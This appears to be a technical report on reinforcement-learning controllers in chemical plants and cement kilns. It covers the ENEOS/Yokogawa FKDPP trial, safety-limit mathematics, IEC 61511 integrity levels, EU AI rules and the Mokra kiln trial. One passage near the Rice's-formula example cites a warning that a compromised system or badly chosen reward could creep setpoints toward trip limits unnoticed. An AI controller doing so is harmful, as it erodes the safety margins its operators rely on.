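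Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS's production technology department, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it worked well. It chose the column after looking for a process that still needed frequent operator action and had a clear objective and useful data. The choice also made the project safer, because a process that people can manage by hand every 15 minutes moves slowly enough for them to take back control. The simulated reactor in the previous section could cross its temperature limit 25 seconds after a one-degree disturbance, too soon for an operator to be called in.

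### How the controller learned

The algorithm is factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, or FKDPP. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). The test case was a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints.

"Factorial" refers to how the algorithm splits up the choice of action. Suppose a plant has ten valves and the controller can move each in five ways. That gives 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, which is far too many to try. If each valve has its own learning agent, the agents together have only 50 options to evaluate. With two valves the reduction is smaller, from 25 combinations to 10 options. "Kernel" refers to how the algorithm estimates how good a situation is, by comparing it with situations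 the controller has already met, so the controller needs fewer trials.

Splitting the action creates a new difficulty. While one agent learns how the plant responds to its valve, the other agents are changing their behaviour too, so the lesson may soon be out of date. FKDPP reduces this problem by penalising large changes in behaviour. Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*, set out the mathematics. Let π(a|x) be the probability that an agent chooses action a in state x, and let π̄ be the same agent's previous rule. The agent maximises

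E[(r₀ − D₀/η) + γ(r₁ − D₁/η) + γ²(r₂ − D₂/η) + … ]

where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the new rule departs from the old one in a given state:

D = Σ π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π̄(a|x)), summed over the possible actions a.

D is zero if the rule has not changed. A small η makes changes expensive. The best new rule then has a simple form:

π(a|x) is proportional to π̄(a|x) × e^(ηQ(x, a))

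Here Q(x, a) is the estimated future reward, including penalties, after taking action a in state x. For example, an agent might begin with equal chances of closing a valve a little, leaving it alone or opening it a little, then estimate that opening is worth one unit more than either alternative. The probability of opening rises from 33% to 45% with η = 0.5, or to 99% with η = 5. With a small η, the agent needs repeated evidence before it strongly favours one action, so one bad estimate does less harm.

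Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials, partly because Yokogawa built its knowledge of plant control into it. Miao and colleagues write that it beat a strategy designed by human experts on production, profit and safety in the simulated vinyl acetate plant. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a faster variant on the same kind of plant and found that it performed comparably to a leading model-based controller.

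### Small updates and safe states

The penalty D compares one rule with another and does not include the plant's operating limits, so a long series of small updates can lead to a rule that breaks them. Once training stops, the penalty has no effect. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the method that aims to make every update an improvement, even with poorly chosen settings. However, a rule with higher expected reward can still violate the limits.

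An experiment on real equipment shows that limiting a controller to small steps guarantees little. In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) used FKDPP's predecessor, which has the same penalty but only one agent. Water ran down through three tanks, and the controller had to keep the lowest tank 30% full by adjusting the flow into the highest. Every two seconds it could move the valve by one or three percentage points in either direction, or leave it alone. Training took 30 trials and about four hours.

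The researchers tried two versions. The one that read the sensors four times per step brought the level under control in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID loop. The PID loop then stayed closer to the target on average. The version that read the sensors once per step never settled, and its level averaged 26.56% and varied by about 12 points either way. Both versions had the same penalty on large updates and cap on valve movements, so these restrictions were not enough to produce good control.

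Yokogawa also uses the reward to train its controllers to respect limits. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the software penalises the agent as it moves away from the desired outcome. Such a penalty does not rule out violations, so any firm limit at Yokkaichi had to come from outside the learned rule.

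### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020 and took 18 months. The team first built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), the simulator was based on the plant's design information, but according to the 2026 account in Control Global, the team used actual plant data. They may have used both. A simulator based only on design information would miss fouling, worn valves and later modifications.

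Engineers then reviewed the trained controller. They compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They checked whether its control was stable, whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators agreed with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

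For about six months after that, the controller only gave advice. Operators read each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed the valve settings into the control system by hand. At one decision every 15 minutes, six months would contain about 17,500 decisions, so this stage could expose the controller to widely varied weather and feed. But it tested the controller and operators together. When operators reject the worst advice, the plant never reaches the states that the advice would have caused, so nobody learns how the controller would have behaved there.

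In the last stage the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action under stated conditions. The team also planned how to respond if the AI system failed, and operators could switch it off at any time.

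In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could switch off the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Switching it off hands the valves back to people, so this fallback depends on people who still know how to run the column by hand. ENEOS said it wanted the controller partly because experienced staff were retiring, and those who remain now get little practice.

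### The record and its sources

The controller ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. Yokogawa was slightly more guarded in its announcement a month after the test, saying that "basically, no human intervention was required." The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40 °C between winter and summer. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

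The companies also report that the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level. The companies have not given the saving in tonnes or explained in their announcements how they allowed for changes in weather or production. The comparison is with operators who had two valves to watch and other work to do, so a good conventional controller might also have saved some of this steam.

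The sources seem to disagree about which controller produced the record. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the "same AI control model" could remain in use after the shutdown. Yokogawa's later customer story describes a new version, modified using data from the plant, that started in April 2022. If the later story is right, the 35 days and the year that followed tested two different versions, so the full four years cannot count as evidence for either one alone.

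All these results come from the companies. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and the trade magazine interviews are with its staff. None of these accounts includes the temperature or level records, the values of the rule-based limits, or how often the limits or the operators overrode the controller. Four uneventful years on one column also provide little evidence about failures that might happen once in several decades.

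More information is public about the safety assessment. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi says that the team checked the controller against the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), explains how such an assessment relates to established methods of hazard analysis. The agency's summary of worked examples (FDMA, 2021) includes one by Yokogawa and JSR on optimising plant operation. The assessment was not entirely independent, because Kobuchi and Masataka Masutani, who led production engineering on the plant's side, had both served on the committee that drew up the guidelines.

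### What a limit on each valve guarantees

A fixed limit is the simplest protection an engineer can put around a learned controller. If a valve is allowed to be between 30% and 70% open and the controller outputs 90%, the software that enforces the limit sends 70%. If this small piece of software works, the command stays in range whatever the controller computes. Engineers can test the software fully without knowing anything about the controller.

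That guarantee covers the valve command. To extend it to the plant, let B be the set of all actions that respect the individual limits. The engineer needs a set of states S_B, inside the operating limits X, such that

f(x, u, w) is in S_B for every x in S_B, every u in B and every w in W.

The safe set defined earlier requires only one suitable action in each state. This condition is much stricter because it requires every action in B to be suitable. Where it holds, even a controller that chose at random from B could not push the plant out of bounds, and how well the controller learned would affect only production and cost.

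Limits on separate valves often fail this test, because valves act together. Imagine a column with a target level of 50% and a permitted range of 45% to 55%. Two valves supply heat, and each may move up to 20 points either side of its normal position. Opening either one by 10 points boils off more liquid and lowers the level by 2 points once the column has settled. If a and b are the two changes in valve position, the level settles at

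50 − 0.2(a + b)

With one valve 20 points further open and the other in its normal position, the level settles at 46%, which is acceptable. With both 20 points further open, it settles at 42%, which is out of bounds even though each command is within its limit. An engineer who tested the valves one at a time would not have found this problem.

One remedy is to tighten each limit to 12.5 points, so that the worst combination settles exactly at the edge of the range. But this permits only 39% of the original combinations of valve positions and forbids many harmless ones, such as opening one valve by 20 points while closing the other by 20. A joint limit, which keeps a + b between −25 and 25, gives the same protection and permits 86% of the original combinations. If a disturbance such as rain can shift the level by 3 points in either direction, a + b has to stay between −10 and 10.

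Even a joint limit fails if the level never settles by itself. In many vessels, the level keeps rising or falling for as long as inflow and outflow differ. If the level in the imaginary column fell by 0.1 percentage points a minute, it would drop from 50% to 45% in 50 minutes, with both valves close to their normal positions. The permitted action then has to depend on the current level. For example, a rule could force the heating valves towards closed as the level nears 45%.

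This weakness matters more when several agents choose their moves separately. Agents that share a reward should learn to coordinate in the situations they meet during training. In an unfamiliar situation, both might open their valves, and separate limits on each valve would not prevent this. ENEOS and Yokogawa have described their rules only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules restrict each valve alone or also depend on the other valve and the level. The firm protection they do describe is a backstop of alarms, interlocks and a safety system. The evidence that the column stays in range during production is its operating record, which is useful but not proof.

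### Other chemical plants

Gopalakrishnan said in December 2025 that Yokogawa had since completed a project with the oil producer Aramco in which several reinforcement learning agents controlled a facility together. He did not describe the limits on these agents, even though the problem of combined actions grows with each agent that controls its own valves.

The German chemical company Evonik uses a learned system only to advise operators on a similar separation. Its subsidiary Oxeno extracts 1-butene from a mixture of hydrocarbons that, like butadiene, have four carbon atoms each. In November 2026 Evonik described the system, COMPAS, which its engineers trained on more than a million operating scenarios simulated with a physical model they had checked against plant data. COMPAS recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them. Evonik reports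 about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications. This figure can't be compared directly with the 40% at Yokkaichi, which refers only to the steam previously used to hold one column's level. Operators at Oxeno can reject a bad recommendation before it affects the plant, but they still have to make every adjustment themselves.

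## What the process safety standards allow a learned controller to do

The column at Yokkaichi relies on alarms, interlocks and a safety system in case its learned controller fails. Engineers use two international standards to decide how reliable such protection has to be. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. A learned controller normally runs as part of the basic control system, so the rules for that system apply to it.

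### From an upset to an accident

The work begins with a hazard study, in which a team lists the events that could hurt people and their causes, likely frequency and consequences. The study includes start-up, shutdown and maintenance. IEC (2003), the first edition of IEC 61511, also requires a record of the team's assumptions, such as how often an upset will require each protective device to act. Engineers call each such event a demand. If the estimated accident frequency is too high, the team divides the risk reduction still needed among independent protection layers, each of which can stop the accident without help from the others.

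Each layer has some probability P of failing on demand. If the layers fail independently,

accident frequency = upset frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

For example, suppose the cooling loop on a reactor fails once every ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten (HSE's typical figure), and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates one such accident in a million years, it must reduce the risk by another factor of 100. A trip that fails once in 200 demands is enough, because it lowers the frequency to once in two million years.

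The standards group safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that acts continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
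| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip in the example falls under SIL 2. The level applies to the sensor, logic and valve together, so buying a certified logic unit is not enough to meet it. IEC 61508 also attaches design requirements to each level, including fault tolerance, self-diagnosis and methods for writing software. IEC tells designers to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to maintain throughout a plant's life. It advises them to consider first making the process less hazardous or adding other layers of protection.

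### Why the layers have to be independent

Multiplying the probabilities works only if one fault cannot disable several layers. Suppose that 30% of the cooling loop's failures happen because its thermometer reads too low, and that the alarm and the trip use the same thermometer. The reactor would then overheat three times a century while the loop, the operator and the trip all received a normal reading, leaving only the relief valve to prevent a burst. The vessel would burst at least 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 times a year, which is 600 times the calculated frequency.

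The IEC requires the safety system to be separate enough that the ordinary control system cannot compromise it. Engineers may not use a safety device for ordinary control if its failure would upset the process and create a demand on the safety function it serves, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

A backup controller does not count as an independent layer either. It shares components and undetected faults with the main controller, according to a note in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which Ed Marszal reads out in a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis. Two copies of the same neural network would have a similar problem, because they would make the same mistake given the same measurements.

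### The limit on what an ordinary controller may claim

Under clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, a hazard study may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. The 2003 and 2016 editions word the clause differently but use the same number.

Marszal, who runs Kenexis and has sat on the American committee for the standard since 1994, says that most companies round this limit to one failure in ten years. He agrees with the many engineers who find it pessimistic, since even a very small plant with 100 loops would then have ten dangerous failures a year. He still defends the limit, because 10⁻⁵ per hour is where SIL 1 begins for a function that acts continuously. Anyone who claims a better rate is treating the loop as safety equipment and has to design, test and document it as such. He also argues that staff can often change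 ordinary control loops without a formal review, which makes human error more likely.

The control system can also be credited with limited protection. In a fired heater, liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace, and the tubes can burst if the flow stops while the flame continues. A control system that detects low flow can turn the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes and avoids a long restart. The 2016 edition lets engineers credit such a function with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

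That edition also limits how many times the same control system can count in one accident sequence. If a fault in the control system starts the sequence, only one protective function in that system can earn credit, but two can if something else starts it, such as a failed pump. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the two items may share a central processor but need separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves.

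These rules give little credit for software placed around a learned controller. In the reactor example, a bad output from the controller could start the sequence, and the operator's alarm, which normally appears through the control system, would use the one allowance. A software limit on the valve, like those at Yokkaichi, would then not change the calculation, however thoroughly engineers had tested it. The same is true of a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes dangerous ones. To get more credit, the owner would have to build the limit or filter to the full standard, as part of a safety system.

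### What four trouble-free years can prove

The clause limits the reliability a team may assume for a controller, but it doesn't guarantee that any controller achieves it. HSE's guidance, reproduced in Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, calls for supporting evidence from operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry databases. Learned controllers have very little of the operating experience that conventional loops have built up over decades.

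Suppose that the four trouble-free years reported at Yokkaichi mean 35,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3.0/35,000 ≈ 0.000086 per hour

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 9 in 100,000 per hour, or three failures every four years. The record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate almost nine times the limit in clause 8.2.2. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. With one failure, it would take 54 years.

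The true rate may be far lower, since the calculation shows only what the record can exclude. It also assumes that:

- the failure rate stays constant and one failure does not make another more likely
- the controller runs unchanged for all 35,000 hours
- somebody notices every dangerous failure, including those that an operator corrects
- future conditions resemble past ones

Several of these are doubtful at Yokkaichi, where the controller may have changed in April 2022 and neither company has published its criteria for failure.

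A constant failure rate is especially doubtful for a learned controller. An electronic part can fail at random, but a network that responds wrongly to a certain feed will probably do so whenever that feed arrives. The IEC classes such design faults as systematic failures and notes that engineers usually cannot quantify them. Ten plants running the same network could accumulate 34 years of experience in less than four, but they would all have the same faults, and if their feeds were similar, they might never receive one that triggers a dangerous failure.

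Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, point out that researchers had shown by 1993 that testing alone cannot provide enough evidence for safety-critical software. A plant owner can still compensate for weak evidence with stronger protection. If the hazard study for the reactor used the statistical bound of 0.75 failures a year instead of 0.1, the estimated accident frequency would rise to nearly four times the tolerable level. A trip that failed once in 750 demands would bring it back to a tolerable level and would still be SIL 2.

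### How a steadier controller can raise the risk

A learned controller can also increase risk without failing. Many processes are more profitable when they run close to a limit, and a controller that reduces fluctuations gives the owner a reason to move the average closer to it. If the owner moves the average too far, ordinary fluctuations will reach the trip point more often.

Suppose that a temperature varies smoothly and randomly around its average, with a bell-shaped spread. Let s be the standard deviation, m the distance from the average to the trip point, and n the number of times a year that the temperature rises through its average. Rice's formula, a standard result in statistics, then gives the number of demands a year:

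D = n × e^(−m²/2s²)

In a hypothetical vessel that trips at 120 °C, the old controller holds an average of 110 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the temperature rises through the average once an hour. This produces about 0.033 demands a year, or one every 31 years. A learned controller then cuts the standard deviation to 1.6 degrees, and the company raises the average to 113 °C. Demands rise to 0.61 a year, or one every 20 months.

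The new controller is 20% steadier, but it causes 19 times as many demands on the trip. If the trip fails once in 200 demands, the vessel would pass the trip point unprotected once in about 330 years instead of once in about 6,100. At 112 °C, the new controller would have caused as many demands as the old one, so the whole increase comes from running one degree hotter than that. Real disturbances rarely follow a bell curve this closely, so an engineer would need plant data to calculate the actual rate.

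At 113.5 °C, the safety function would have to act more than twice a year. HSE classes safety functions that have to act more than once a year as high-demand and rates them by failures per hour, so the original calculation, which used the probability of failure on demand, would no longer be suitable.

IEC requires the safety system's specification to state the assumed demand rate, and the owner to check that rate against actual operation. This check could expose a controller that runs too close to its limits, but only slowly, because at 0.61 demands a year there is a 54% chance that the first year passes without a trip. An owner who also recorded how close the temperature came to the trip point would get an earlier warning.

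Slow changes are also easy to miss because each step can look plausible. Koelemij (2026) warns in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that a compromised system could move setpoints gradually in this way until little margin remains. A badly chosen reward could have the same effect without an attacker.

### Where the rules stand on neural networks

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that IEC 61511 does not currently consider neural networks for safety systems. The standard does not explicitly ban them, but anyone who put a network in a safety system would still have to meet every requirement without specific guidance on learned software.

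The most relevant international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risks. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI (as at Yokkaichi), and the use of AI to design safety functions.

The same organisations are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The series could eventually give engineers agreed requirements for learned software, but a plant owner cannot treat a draft as a settled standard.

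The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in effect since 27 July 2026, revised the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation and automation is exempt, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, according to a recital in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

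A controller sold to save steam would therefore qualify only if its failure endangered someone. The new definition and exemption do not specify whether to judge the controller alone or together with the trip that shuts the process down. A controller that can overheat a reactor is clearly dangerous on its own, but with a working trip the same fault would usually just stop production.

Even then, the high-risk duties apply only to products and uses listed in the Act. These include pressure equipment and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical or cement production as such. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Machinery is now covered by its own safety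 law, so the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

Official advice on operating such systems is more specific, but voluntary. Nine cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to limit such control unless a person is involved in the decisions, to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, and to add the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

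Adding an operator who fails one time in ten reduces the risk by only a factor of ten. The operator also needs enough time to act and at least some information from a source other than the controller.

### Should safety ever depend on the learned part?

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that a plant can use AI safely even if nobody can show that the AI itself is safe. In the design they prefer, the plant keeps its independent safety function and its old control logic. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the old logic to control it. The safety function prevents accidents, and the monitor reduces unnecessary trips. The AI can continue to learn, because the safety argument does not depend on how it works. Engineers only have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function.

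Some systems have no independent safety function, so the monitor and the old logic have to prevent accidents themselves. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the process changes slowly enough. The monitor must hand over control while the plant is still inside the safe set, that is, before it reaches an unsafe state and while the old logic can still recover.

Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, is stricter. He would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but never change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards, because process safety assumes that any operator, sensor or controller can eventually be wrong.

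This approach is sound for sudden accidents, but it leaves much of the plant's performance unprotected. A trip won't prevent months of poor product, and a furnace tube that runs slightly too hot can lose years of service life without reaching the trip point. IEC mentions economic losses only in a note that it may be beneficial to consider them. The monitor proposed by Winther and Fredriksen can reduce lost production, but only for problems that its designers knew how to recognise.

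Critics can also object that the rules give too little credit for mathematical proof. Fink and colleagues report that newer documents on machine learning, including TR 5469 and a specification for cars, recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. Suppose engineers proved that a network never closes the cooling valve when the measured temperature is above 170 °C. Under IEC 61511, they still could not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours in the hazard study unless the owner built the loop to the full standard.

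The network's size partly determines whether such proofs are practical. Winther and Fredriksen consider it unrealistic to formally verify networks with many parameters. Fink and colleagues report that the best tools have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of units, although proofs about how a network and a plant interact over time are harder. A controller for a few valves may need far fewer units, so its size need not rule out a proof.

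The stronger reason for the limit is that a proof about the network does not cover the rest of the loop. A thermometer can still read low, a valve can stick, and a technician can load the wrong version of the software. If the network's mistakes cause one third of dangerous failures, a proof that rules out all of those mistakes lowers the expected rate from one failure in 10 years to one in 15 years. That improvement is worth having, but it does not justify removing a trip that reduces the risk by a factor of 200.

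A proof could be more useful for supporting the assumed demand rate. If engineers can prove that the controller keeps the temperature at least eight degrees below the trip point under a stated range of disturbances, only larger disturbances or faults elsewhere should trigger the trip. The plant would also shut down less often, a benefit that the integrity levels do not measure.

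## Cement kilns run by learned controllers

Cement makers have good reason to avoid needless shutdowns, because stopping a hot kiln can damage it and restarting it takes a day or more. They also spend heavily on fuel. Several companies now sell learned controllers that they say will steady kilns and lower fuel bills. Most of these products adjust the targets of the plant's existing conventional controller, but one supplier, Gigaton, aims to replace it.

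### How a kiln makes clinker

Powdered limestone and clay, known as raw meal, start in the preheater, a tower 50 to 120 metres high. Exhaust gas from the kiln rises through a series of cyclones and heats the meal as it descends. The calciner below burns up to 65% of the fuel and drives carbon dioxide out of the limestone, leaving lime. The meal enters the kiln, a rotating tube, at about 870 °C and moves slowly towards the flame. In the burning zone it reaches 1,400 to 1,500 °C, and the lime combines with silica and other oxides to form clinker. Air then cools the clinker and carries much of its heat back to the burners. These figures come from the European Union's guide to the industry, by Schorcht, Kourti and colleagues (2013), *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for the Production of Cement*.

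Reusing the heat saves fuel but links all the stages. If the air returning from the cooler is less hot than usual, the flame weakens and the clinker carries less heat into the cooler. The exhaust gas also carries the disturbance up to the preheater, where it affects meal that will reach the burning zone later.

Fuel is a frequent source of such disturbances. Schorcht and colleagues report that waste-derived fuels replace more than 80% of the fossil fuel at some European plants. Gigaton, then called Carbon Re, noted in ZKG (*Cement's green challenge isn't just emissions*) that the heat content and moisture of these fuels change from one delivery to the next. A wet load cools the burning zone, and a dry one suddenly needs more air.

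Operators learn late how a disturbance has affected the clinker. The main quality measure is free lime, which is uncombined lime. Too much of it can make hardened concrete expand and crack, while very little usually means that the kiln is burning more fuel than it needs. Laboratory staff measure it in samples of cooled clinker. If they test a sample every two hours and each result arrives 90 minutes after the clinker left the burning zone, a fault that begins just after one sample's clinker has left will not appear in a result for three and a half hours. A kiln that makes 4,000 tonnes a day will have produced about 580 tonnes by then.

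Some plants use a soft sensor, a model that estimates a slow measurement from faster ones. ABB's *Process Performance for Decarbonization at PT. Cemindo Gemilang, Tbk* describes models for an Indonesian producer that predict free lime from historical data. A limit on the estimated value needs a margin for the estimate's error.

### The limits and the cost of a stop

A kiln's limits protect different things:

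| Quantity | Mainly protects | Danger outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide in the exhaust gas | People | Explosion in an electric dust filter |
| Temperature in the coal mill | People | Fire or explosion |
| Dust, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from the stack | People nearby | Air pollution |
| Temperature of the steel shell | Equipment | Weak or warped steel where the bricks have worn away |
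| Pressure drop across the preheater | Equipment and output | Blocked cyclones |
| Temperature in the burning zone | Quality and the brick lining | Free lime if too low, wasted fuel and worn bricks if too high |
| Free lime in the clinker | Quality | Concrete that expands and cracks |

A change that helps meet one limit can make another harder to meet. More air reduces carbon monoxide but carries more heat up the chimney. Many plants inject ammonia to remove nitrogen oxides, which works only where the gas is between 830 and 1,050 °C. The ammonia escapes unused in cooler gas and forms more nitrogen oxides in much hotter gas.

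When operators shut down a hot kiln, they have to keep turning it while it cools, using an auxiliary drive that usually has its own power source. The tube is heavy, and hot material lies along the bottom, so a tube that stands still heats unevenly and bends. Cooling also shrinks the lining bricks and loosens the protective crust of clinker on them, and fast reheating can crack the bricks. Crews therefore warm the kiln gradually, typically over a day or more. They may need conventional fuel to do this, because EU rules prohibit plants from burning waste fuel until the kiln is hot enough to burn it properly.

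Deposits can force a kiln to stop. They build up as chlorides, sulphur and alkalis circulate between the kiln and the preheater. Schorcht and colleagues report that in older designs these deposits frequently blocked the cyclones and stopped the kiln for several days. A kiln that makes 4,000 tonnes of clinker a day loses 12,000 tonnes of production in a three-day stop. A controller that prevented a few blockages could easily be worth more than one that saved a little fuel.

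### A trip that releases dust

Many kilns clean their exhaust gas with an electrostatic precipitator, which charges dust particles and collects them on metal plates. The high voltage can cause sparks, which could ignite the exhaust if it contained enough carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns with too little air, and organic matter in the raw materials also produces some. When its concentration reaches a set level, a trip switches off the precipitator. This prevents sparks, but the kiln's dust then goes up the chimney unfiltered.

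The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 26 March 2013* (2013) limits these trips to less than 30 minutes a year in total. Even that could release a lot of dust, because gas leaving the preheater can carry up to 100 grams per cubic metre, while the Commission's upper level for filtered gas is 20 milligrams. If all of that dust escaped, 30 minutes without the filter would release as much as about 104 days of filtered running at the upper level. The real figure is lower because some dust settles before it reaches the chimney. Engineers accept the release because an explosion could kill someone.

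Switching off the filter doesn't correct the combustion that caused the trip, so a person or another control still has to reduce the fuel or add air. The European Commission notes that these trips happen mostly during start-up, so a controller that stops the kiln needlessly will probably cause more of them.

A learned controller can affect the frequency of trips more directly, through its target for oxygen in the exhaust gas. Plants keep this low because excess air wastes heat. In a simple calculation that ignores the carbon dioxide from the limestone, the share of excess air is

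O₂/(21 − O₂)

where O₂ is the percentage of oxygen left after combustion. At 3% oxygen, the kiln has 16.7% more air than the fuel needs. At 2%, it has 10.5% more. Now suppose that a drier load of waste raises the heat input by 12%, and the air needed rises by the same share. The kiln at 3% still has enough air. The kiln at 2% runs short and produces carbon monoxide. Imperfect mixing can produce some even when there is enough air overall.

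Carbon Re sells software that adjusts this target as the fuel and the kiln change. In ZKG's *AI-powered decarbonisation*, the company explains that plants usually pick a cautious oxygen target and keep it, even when the current fuel needs less air. The company reports a typical saving of 10 kilocalories per kilogram of clinker, which is about 1.3 to 1.4% of the heat an efficient new kiln uses. Lowering the target need not increase the risk if the software does so only while the fuel is steady. But some surges happen when wet fuel sticks in a feeder and then breaks loose, and data on the average fuel mix may not predict them.

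### One month on, one month off at Mokra

The best-documented trial took place at Heidelberg Materials' Mokra plant in Czechia. The kiln already had Expert Optimizer, ABB's predictive control product. Carbon Re added software that adjusted Expert Optimizer's targets in closed loop, so no operator had to approve each change. World Cement published the results in October 2024 in *Heidelberg Materials and Carbon Re AI integration to improve kiln performance*.

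In the first month, the fuel cost index fell by 4.1% and carbon dioxide from fuel fell by 4.5 kg per tonne of clinker, or about 2%. The variance of tricalcium silicate, the mineral that gives cement most of its early strength, fell by 33%. Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercial arm and an investor in Carbon Re, reports in *AI for Industrial Decarbonisation* that the plant confirmed the results in a test with one month on and one month off. After adjusting for fuel mix and raw material quality, the plant found that the kiln used 2.2% less heat per tonne.

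According to the company's article in ZKG, the plant compared fuel stocks for the month under closed-loop control with those for the month before. This is only one comparison, and although the adjustment accounts for some differences between the months, worn bricks, repairs, the weather or a more attentive crew could also have changed the result. A stronger test would switch the software on and off in random order over many weeks and exclude the hours after each switch, while the kiln settles. ABB called the work in Czechia an exploratory project.

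Mokra's 2.2% saving is a plausible size. ABB's *Nippon Steel cement plant reports energy and quality improvements* gives the same figure for a Japanese kiln that installed Expert Optimizer without Carbon Re's software. Mokra's saving may have been harder to obtain because it came on top of what ABB's product had already achieved there. But a plant without good predictive control might save as much by installing that first.

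The published results include no safety data, such as the number of carbon monoxide trips, kiln stops or blockages, the highest shell temperatures, or how often operators took over. Even with that data, one month would be too short to prove much. With no trips in 730 hours, the 95% upper bound from the previous section would still be 36 trips a year. At two and a half minutes each, those trips would total 90 minutes, three times the Commission's limit.

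Comparing the two months would not help much either, because a test this short would often miss a doubling of the trip rate. Suppose the kiln averages one trip a month under ABB's controller alone and two a month with the learned software. If trips occur independently, there is a 39% chance that the month with the software will have no more trips than the month without it.

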